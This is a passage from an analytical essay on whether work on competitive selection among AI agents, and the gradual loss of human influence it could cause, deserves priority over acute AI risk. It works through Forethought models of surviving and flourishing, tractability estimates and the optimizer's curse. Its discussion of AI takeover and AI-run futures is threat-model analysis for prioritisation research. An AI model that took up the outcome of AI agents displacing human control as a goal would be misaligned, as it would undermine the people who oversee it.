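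Mowshowitz raises the coordination objection by asking how people will agree to stop deploying advanced AI if they cannot agree to pause its development. A few companies develop the most capable systems, and governments know who they are, whereas deployment involves every firm, official and household that would gain from handing over a task to AI. Restraining all of them would take rules far more intrusive than a ban on building the systems, and any country that held back would fall behind those that did not.

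This is a strong argument against stopping deployment everywhere, but a much weaker one against limits in a few places. A country that insists on human judges gets slower courts, but it does not lose its export markets the following year. Armies are the hard case, because a slower army can lose a war. Governments can also reach millions of users by regulating the few developers that supply them, as mandatory interoperability would, though models that anyone can download and modify would weaken that kind of control. Partial limits still help if they last until a better agreement is possible.

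In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Trammell raise two further doubts about work to improve the long-run future, which includes work on selection. One is that the public does not demand such improvements, so campaigners may have to persuade people to care about something new, and may meet opposition. For example, owners of AI systems have a selfish reason to deny those systems any rights, even if rights turned out to be justified.

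An issue nobody cares about may also have few opponents, so a small group can sometimes get a sensible proposal adopted with little resistance. MacAskill and Trammell give the example of resources beyond the solar system. Selection among AI agents fits this argument less well, because companies will make money from the winning agents and will defend them. But the issue may also have more potential supporters. Some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Laws that protect consumers from choices they later regret have a long history, and a campaign could build on that without asking anyone to care about the next million years.

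The other doubt is that one actor can take few useful measures alone. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a single company can pay for alignment research, but rules for competing agents need other people's consent, often in several countries. Some of the work described here needs no such consent. A hospital can test its overseers, a developer can publish what its users reward, and three researchers can release a model of 1930. But nearly all of this work produces only knowledge, so its value depends on how likely others are to act on it.

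Duvenaud accepts much of the pessimistic case. He said that aligning a whole civilisation was even more underfunded, relative to its importance, than research on losing control of AI, but also "way harder to make progress on". He also called it less neglected in one sense, since hardly anyone opposes better institutions and many people already try to build them. He thinks the missing work is on how institutions could use AI, done by people who take seriously the possibility that human influence will otherwise disappear.

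### How much can tractability vary?

MacAskill and Trammell offer a general reason not to give up. They think tractability varies less between problems than scale or neglectedness does. Suppose returns are logarithmic and doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. If another problem is ten times less tractable, a doubling solves 1%, so solving 10% takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the resources. If a problem is ten times more tractable, one doubling solves all of it, and a large neglected problem like that would be rare. They conclude that problems that seem at all tractable often differ in tractability by no more than about a hundredfold.

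The upper limit exists because nobody can solve more than 100% of a problem. Nothing similar limits the low end, where a doubling could solve 0.01% of a problem or none of it. The words "at all tractable" implicitly exclude those cases. MacAskill and Trammell make much the same exceptions as Cotton-Barratt, for problems that are impossible even in theory or have no plan of attack, and they don't think the areas they recommend are like that.

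People have brought competition under rules before, as the fishers of Alanya did, so selection passes the first test. On the second, researchers have a plan for measuring influence and simulating competition, but nobody has a convincing plan for a stable outcome. Kulveit and colleagues admit that they lack a positive vision of how people could keep real influence in a society with very capable AI. Small advances in knowledge are therefore much more likely than a large reduction in the risk, and the tractability of gaining knowledge is a poor basis for estimating the tractability of reducing the risk.

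MacAskill and Trammell also argue that if hardly anyone has explored a problem, its expected tractability can't be very low. If doubling the effort on selection had a 10% chance of solving 10% of the problem and otherwise achieved nothing, the expected result would be 1%, only ten times worse than a sure 10%. But if the chance were 0.1%, the expected result would fall to 0.01%, and an analyst can't determine which chance to use from ignorance alone. Selection is also not wholly unexplored, since people have tried for centuries to govern competition between firms and states, with mixed results.

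A third argument is that many separate lines of work are unlikely all to be hopeless. This is more convincing for the long-run future in general than for selection. Human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on AI ownership all work less well if rival countries refuse to take part, so such a refusal could make several of them fail together. Work on measurement and on models of the past does not have this weakness.

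### AI safety as a precedent

MacAskill and Trammell are most encouraged by the growth of AI safety, a field that once had almost nowhere to work. Work against engineered pandemics grew from a similar start. They credit research that clarified what to do, new organisations that could use money and staff, and scientific progress, particularly in machine learning. They want newer fields to start with small versions of their problems, as AI safety did.

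Machine learning gave safety researchers models to experiment on. A researcher who thinks a training method makes models more honest can train one model with it and one without, compare them, and start again the next day. Researchers who work on selection among AI agents can now study small versions of their problem too. They can run thousands of agents through a simulated market, or study which traits users reward in real products.

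Simulations of selection are less realistic than laboratory tests of language models. The model in a laboratory is often the same one that customers use, but a simulated market leaves out courts, elections, friendships and most of what makes people resist a bad outcome. Researchers also can't copy a society, change one law in half the copies and wait fifty years. Historical cases and differences between countries can provide some of the missing evidence, as they do in economics, but they give slower and less certain answers.

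An AI company can put a safety researcher's better training method into its next model, and may earn more because its products behave better. Companies have no such incentive to act on a finding that some profitable kind of agent should be restricted, so a legislature would have to act first. This difference matters more than the quality of the experiments. It suggests looking for cases where commercial and public interests overlap, such as a bank that wants to know whether its staff still catch the AI's mistakes.

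The precedent also suffers from selection bias, because AI safety and pandemic prevention are fields that grew. A fair test would include neglected problems that attracted early researchers but never developed into fields. Growth also shows only that people have found things to do, and the danger may not have fallen. MacAskill and Trammell say that field-building is arguably still the main way that current AI safety work has an impact.

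AI safety research improved partly because the technology its researchers worried about began to exist. The same may happen here as companies let agents buy, sell and negotiate with each other in real markets. Researchers could then observe selection instead of simulating it, provided that companies share the data. An early researcher could make that more likely by agreeing with developers now on what to record, because the traits of agents that have lost their customers will be hard to reconstruct later.

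## What do the estimates say when they are combined?

An analyst has to combine scale, neglectedness and tractability in one calculation to say where the next person should work. The most explicit published attempt is Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, in which MacAskill and Trammell compare improving the long-run future with surviving this century. They don't estimate anything for selection among AI agents, but an analyst can adapt their model to it.

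### Surviving and flourishing

The model splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the chance that no event by 2100 all but guarantees a nearly worthless future. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if no such event ever happens. MacAskill and Trammell measure value as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, which is roughly a future better than 99.99% of what an analyst thinks might happen. A future is nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Human extinction usually leads to such a future, and so does a takeover by an AI that fills the universe with something pointless.

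They illustrate the model with S = 80% and F = 10%, which gives an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 10% = 0.1%, and raising F by one point adds 80% × 0.01 = 0.8%, eight times as much.

The three-factor formula instead compares closing the same share of each gap. S is 20 points below its maximum, so closing 1% of that gap raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.02% of the best feasible value. F is 90 points below its maximum, so closing 1% of that gap raises F by 0.9 points and adds 0.72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* that raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole 20% risk of not surviving.

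In general, the ratio is

S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S))

and it is extremely sensitive to both guesses. With S at 65% and F at 50% it is 1.9, and with S at 99% and F at 1% it is 9,801. MacAskill and Trammell consider that whole range reasonable, lean towards the higher end and settle on a ratio of about 100.

Many early objections were about S. In the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), MacAskill's announcement of the essay series, someone working full time on alignment argued that people become more pessimistic the longer they study the problem, and that nobody who looks closely can defend a risk of disaster below 10%. Others replied that pessimists are more likely to enter the field. MacAskill had cited forecasts of human extinction this century of about 4% and 1%, but these leave out takeovers that people survive, and he later said he hadn't meant to put much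 weight on the 1% figure.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he also pointed out that his example already assumes a 20% risk, and that if F is 10%, his argument about scale works for any risk below 90%. This is correct, since the ratio is above one whenever S is greater than F. But the ratio shrinks quickly as the risk rises. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, the ratio is 9, a quarter of the original.

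### From 100 times to "the same ballpark"

Alongside the factor of 100 for scale, MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The least favourable combination gives 100 × 10 ÷ 100 = 10, and the most favourable gives 100 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,000. On these figures, one more person working on Flourishing does 10 to 1,000 times as much good as one more working on Surviving. MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". They say that neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, but that leaves the factor of 100 for scale, and they don't explain why their conclusion is so much weaker than a hundredfold advantage.

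The deferral discount can't be the reason, because they already cite the late arrival of some problems as a reason for low tractability. Doubt about scale might explain it. With their least favourable S and F, which give a ratio of 1.9, the combined range is 0.19 to 19, and "the same ballpark" is a fair summary.

MacAskill and Trammell may also be thinking about how to divide people between the two problems, though probably not, because their conclusion also counts neglectedness in favour of Flourishing. Under logarithmic returns, people should keep moving between the fields until the fields' sizes are in proportion to scale × tractability. On MacAskill and Trammell's guesses, Flourishing should end up with 1 to 10 times as many people as Surviving, which would make it a comparable priority in this sense.

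The most likely explanation is that they don't trust the multiplication to within a factor of 100. In Forethought's introduction to the series, MacAskill calls tractability the strongest objection and says it is why he isn't confident that Flourishing deserves higher priority. This distrust is sensible, but it should apply equally to a similar calculation for selection, whatever the result.

The guesses for neglectedness and tractability also depend on each other, since a lack of public demand makes Flourishing both more neglected and less tractable. If this lack of demand explains most of both guesses, a problem that is 100 times more neglected will also be about 100 times less tractable. The combined answer then stays close to 100 instead of ranging from 10 to 1,000. An analyst who learns that the public cares more than expected about AI agents taking over the economy should therefore revise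 both estimates for selection, lowering neglectedness and raising tractability.

MacAskill and Trammell's argument about demand also assumes that self-interest will eventually bring more resources to Surviving. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* replied that a developer who gives up a dangerous project rarely stops others from pursuing it, so everyone can want to survive and still take the risk. MacAskill somewhat disagreed but found this plausible. If the commenter is right, competition will keep Surviving neglected too, so Flourishing's lead in neglectedness will be smaller.

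Few people are producing rival estimates. Clatterbuck, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Cause prio cruxes in 2026?*, report that the vast majority of this kind of research now compares projects within one cause area. The guess about neglectedness dates from August 2025 and is getting old. AIS Collab (2026) scheduled a nine-week pilot course for people deciding whether to make work on better futures their focus. If a few dozen people joined the field, the ratio would change noticeably, because it starts from about ten people.

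### How much of the loss comes from selection?

Selection is only one of many reasons F can fall short. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists gradual disempowerment among about a dozen areas, along with AI-enabled coups, the rights of AI systems and the governance of space. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill's chapter on what to do has headings for several of these areas, but none for selection.

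Losses of this kind multiply, so dividing the factor of 100 equally among a dozen problems would be a mistake. According to *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay *No Easy Eutopia* treats the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between zero and one. Suppose that everything else would leave the value of the future, F, at 20%, and that selection halves it to 10%. Solving selection alone would then raise F back to 20%, recovering 10 of the 90 lost points, or 11%. The scale of selection relative to Surviving is therefore 11% of 36, or 4.

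More generally, if selection leaves a fraction c of the value that the future would otherwise have had, its scale relative to Surviving is

S / (1 − S) × (1/c − 1)

F drops out of the formula because the future's other shortfalls reduce the benefit of surviving and the benefit of solving selection by the same proportion. With S at 80%, selection has 4 times the scale of Surviving if it halves the value of the future, 36 times if it removes 90%, and less than half if it removes 10%. So analysts can't apply MacAskill and Trammell's factor of 100 to selection unless they think selection causes nearly all of the loss.

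The size of the loss also depends on which futures selection makes worse. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes a simple model with a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. Every other future is worth 1% as much. F is then 10.9%. It would fall only to about 10.5% if competition halved the value of the ordinary futures, but to 1% if competition ruled out the near-best ones. In this model, competition therefore destroys very little value if it makes most people's lives somewhat worse, but a lot if it prevents anyone from deliberately aiming for something much better.

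Even a model this simple is easy to get wrong. Bentham's Bulldog treats the loss from extinction risk as equivalent to a 1.9% drop in the chance of a near-best future, but the stated inputs give about 1.2 percentage points. The correction strengthens the conclusion that extinction risk is the smaller problem.

### Where the verdict changes

The following calculation compares one more person working on selection with one more working on acute AI risk:

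relative value = 36 × q × 22 × t × d

Here q is selection's share of the lost value of surviving futures, t is the tractability of work on selection relative to acute work, and d is the fraction of that work's value that remains after the deferral discount. Only one of the inputs comes from a count.

| Input | Value used | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of Flourishing relative to Surviving | 36 | MacAskill and Trammell's illustrative S and F |
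| People working on acute AI risk | 1,100 | McAleese's count |
| People working on selection | 50 | Placeholder |
| q | 50%, 10% or 1% | Invented |
| t | 1/10 or 1/100 | MacAskill and Trammell's guess for all of Flourishing |
| d | 1 or 1/10 | No discount, or MacAskill and Trammell's illustrative 90% |

The results below are multiples of the good done by one more person working on acute AI risk.

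| Selection's share of the loss | t = 1/10, no discount | t = 1/10, 90% discount | t = 1/100, no discount | t = 1/100, 90% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

If selection is ten times less tractable than acute work and there is no discount, the next person should work on selection as long as it causes more than about 1.3% of the loss. Either a 90% discount or another tenfold cut in tractability raises that threshold to about 13%. With both, no share of the loss is large enough to justify choosing selection. But the last column probably counts the same doubt twice, because MacAskill and Trammell's guess of 1/100 already allows for problems that arise late. An analyst who estimates tractability separately from timing could still arrive at that column's values without double counting.

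Three of the results are 0.79, which slightly favors acute work. If the scale ratio is 100, as MacAskill and Trammell guess, rather than 36, all three rise to 2.2 and favor work on selection. A 50% chance of catastrophe would instead cut every number in the table to a quarter of its value. The count of 1,100 people excludes those who work on pandemics and war, although S includes both risks. Adding them would raise the figures for selection.

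We can use the same inputs to estimate how large the field should be, without relying on the uncertain count of people already working on selection. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when the number of people working on selection is 1,100 × 36 × q × t × d. With q and t both at 10%, that is about 400 people without a discount and 40 with one. Forty is several times the 5 to 10 people in the narrow field, but within the 29 to 100 for the middle field. q must cover the same problems as the headcount, so a narrower field needs a smaller q.

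### Some effects of selection fall outside F

The table treats selection as part of Flourishing (F), but some of its effects belong under S. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi count it as an existential catastrophe if evolutionary processes permanently erode everything of value, even if people are still alive. Competition lowers S if it makes that outcome all but certain by 2100, but it lowers F if it leaves a future worth 0.2% of the best feasible one.

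If the erosion becomes inevitable only in 2150, it affects neither. F assumes survival in later centuries as well, and MacAskill and Trammell assume, for simplicity, that nothing people do now can change the chance of that survival. This assumption fits poorly with a process that could take a long time.

A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* raised a related objection, that surviving one century achieves little unless the risk then stays low. MacAskill answered that later risks reduce the value of work on S and on F equally, and that work to reduce those risks would look more like work on F. His first point is right for most comparisons, but if work on selection lowers the risk in later centuries, the model omits that benefit.

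A very small difference in how the future goes can also change the scale ratio if it crosses the boundary between S and F. Suppose again that S is 80% and F is 10%, and that in an eighth of the surviving futures competition leaves only 0.2% of the best feasible value. If it left 0.05% instead, those futures would count as failures to survive. S would drop to 70%, F would rise to about 11.4%, and the scale ratio would fall from 36 to 18. People already draw this boundary in different places. One participant in the *Discussion thread* for an EA Forum debate on existential choices thought that work on AI risk was almost entirely about improving futures in which "we" survive, even if all the humans die.

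MacAskill and Assadi offer a way round this. Let P be the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids one, with the subscript 0 for the world without some action and 1 for the world with it. The gain from the action is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Suppose a rule about competing agents raises P from 80% to 80.1% and K from 10% to 10.05% (invented figures). The rule would add 0.01% of the best feasible value through the first term and 0.04% through the second. An analyst can add the two gains together without deciding whether selection is really about survival.

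An intervention can also improve one term while worsening another. In an example from *Against Maxipok*, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would reduce the value of the future by 5% by making the world more authoritarian and less diverse. Maxipok is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the principle that altruists should simply minimise existential risk, which would favour this government. The paper argues against that principle. One commenter worried that the paper attacked only a strict version of it, and thought it could still be a useful rule of thumb. For selection it would often be a poor one, because world government is also among the few things that might stop the competition, and counting only the reduction in risk would leave out any loss in the future's value.

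The model would also fail if selection drove every surviving society towards the same end state, since nobody could then improve F. MacAskill and Assadi find such convergence hard to believe, partly because they expect future people to understand evolutionary forces well enough to coordinate against them. But if such coordination is likely, selection also destroys less value, and q should be smaller.

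### Are the worlds that need saving worse?

MacAskill and Trammell argue that the simple version of the model overestimates the value of survival, because a world that needs intervention to avoid catastrophe is probably badly run. In their example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk still averages 20%, but 95% of the catastrophes happen in the badly run world, so the average value of a future saved by intervention is only 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of the original estimate.

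A commenter on the announcement objected that competition makes AI dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, so the worlds most at risk may be unusually good in other ways. A world under a single ruler might be more likely to survive but less likely to flourish. MacAskill agreed about the past but doubted that it was a guide to the future. He argued that competition favoured societies that made scientific and economic progress, and that this advantage will matter less once science is nearly complete. He also suggested that some chance of a near-best future under one decision-maker could be worth more than a guaranteed acceptable future. He said he felt "really torn" about centralisation and shared the usual presumption against it.

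This disagreement affects whether restraining selection would help at all. If competition still produces most of what is good about a society, rules that limit it could lower F while raising S.

The same kind of correction applies to selection. MacAskill and Trammell see no strong reason to think that worlds where people manage to raise F are especially dangerous. Worlds where work on selection helps may well be, because fierce competition between developers worsens both the selection problem and the risk of catastrophe. If the work mattered only in worlds with a 38% risk of catastrophe, S would be 62% in those worlds. That would lower the work's value by less than a quarter, a small change compared with the other corrections.

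*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* also argues that the series exaggerates how well anyone can predict the effects of acting early. Its example is a space treaty signed now, which could prevent a better one that superintelligent AI might later have helped to write. A rule for AI agents could also prevent a better one. The table can't show this risk, because it gives selection work a positive tractability throughout. If a rule is as likely to do harm as good, and in equal amounts, its expected value is zero whatever the size of q.

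### Could a future run by AI be good?

The size of the loss depends on what a future under successful AI agents would be worth. MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans stay in control, but rejected this because the line is blurry and because they don't think futures outside human control have roughly zero value. They also want some people to work on making such futures better.

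In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse distinguishes two views of what makes a future great. On what he calls a "humanity forever" view, great futures continue recognisably human values, and a future in which AI successors make the decisions might seem empty even if nothing in it offends anybody. On the other view, which he associates with Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", a great future must be radically different from the present, perhaps with different kinds of beings in charge. Both sides want to prevent obvious catastrophes. Moorhouse thinks they could disagree profoundly about what should come next, though they might find a compromise.

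Suppose people would otherwise run a future worth 10%, competition is certain to leave AI agents in control instead, and S is 80%. The formula for c then gives the following results.

| Value of the AI-run future (invented) | Fraction of value left, c | Scale of selection relative to Surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 36 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 2 | −2 |

In the last row, preventing the handover would do harm. Someone who thinks 5% and 15% are equally likely expects no loss on average, although finding out which is right would be valuable. Economics and experiments on AI agents can't settle this on their own, because the answer depends partly on what makes a life or a society good.

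People disagree sharply even about simple cases. A commenter on the announcement quoted an exchange in which the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that any utilitarian would fight on the side of aliens who could be happier on Earth than people are. The philosopher Peter Singer replied that he would, which another commenter found chilling. MacAskill expects digital beings to outnumber wild animals more than a billion to one, because the sun produces about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If he is right, F could depend far more on whether the winning agents can and do suffer than on who is in charge.

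People who believe in worthy successors still have reason to care about selection, because the agents that spread fastest may not be worthy ones. Studying which traits spread is valuable on both views, while keeping human reviewers in charge is valuable mainly on the first.

One participant in Moorhouse's thread went further and argued that if people redesign themselves and their descendants, and evolutionary pressures select their beliefs, the future should be neutral in expectation. Moorhouse thought this kind of view was coherent but warned against taking a low percentage to mean an empty future, since a future far better than the present could still achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Oddly, the model's threshold counts a future worth a ten-thousandth of the best feasible one as a failure to survive, even if everyone in it is happier than anyone alive today.

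The opposite worry is that F could be negative, for example if competition produced vast numbers of suffering digital workers. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, because otherwise raising S would do harm. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls it a major mistake to leave out negative futures. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider such futures very unlikely. F can be positive even if some possible futures are negative. For example, a 90% chance of a future worth 12% and a 10% chance of one worth −8% also give an F of 10%. If selection causes the negative futures, preventing it could matter far more than a modest average suggests.

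### Multiplying rough guesses

According to the same critique, if the value of the future is a product of hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve only 10⁻²⁰ of what is possible, and even work on Flourishing that looks hopeless would be worth more than work on survival. A number that extreme mostly reflects the decision to multiply hundreds of factors. The result wouldn't apply to selection anyway, because F cancels out of the comparison with Surviving.

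More ordinary errors also add up. The table gives a result of 0.79 when q, t and d are all 10%. If the 90% interval for each of the three extends a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the result extends a factor of about 54 in either direction, from 0.015 to 43. The chance that selection work is the better choice is then a little under a half.

Yet the average result is about 7, even if none of the three inputs can exceed 100%. The few cases in which selection is a large, tractable and urgent problem outweigh the many in which the work achieves little. Two analysts could therefore agree about every input and still disagree about where to send the next person. One who maximises expected value would choose selection, while one who goes by the middle estimate would slightly favour acute work.

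The optimiser's curse is a good reason to distrust the average. *The best cause will disappoint you*, by titotal, explains that when someone makes noisy estimates of several options and picks the highest, that estimate tends to be too high. The EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. If each estimate is unbiased but has a standard deviation of one, the highest will be 0.85 too high on average. This error grows with the number of options and the noise in the estimates.

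The standard correction is to pull each estimate towards the typical value. If the true values of serious causes typically differ by a factor of three, and calculations like this one are typically wrong by a factor of ten, an estimated advantage of 100 shrinks to about 2.3. These spreads are invented, and both are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. A correction of that size would explain how a hundredfold advantage could end up in "the same ballpark", although MacAskill and Trammell don't mention making one. If causes typically differ by a factor of ten instead, the advantage shrinks only to 10.

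The forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* describes a blunter remedy called "cluster thinking", in which people consider several perspectives separately and limit the weight of each. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another then counts for no more than an argument that it is 10 times as promising. Here, this would stop the scale argument from overwhelming doubts about tractability.

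A commenter in *Given the optimizer's cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* thought it was a real stretch to apply the optimizer's curse to whole fields such as AI safety, noting that the underlying argument used a toy model in which nobody updates on evidence and serious threats hardly exist. But the commenter accepted that the curse might well inflate estimates for a single, narrowly defined risk that is speculative and unresearched. Selection among AI agents fits that description, at least under the narrow boundary.
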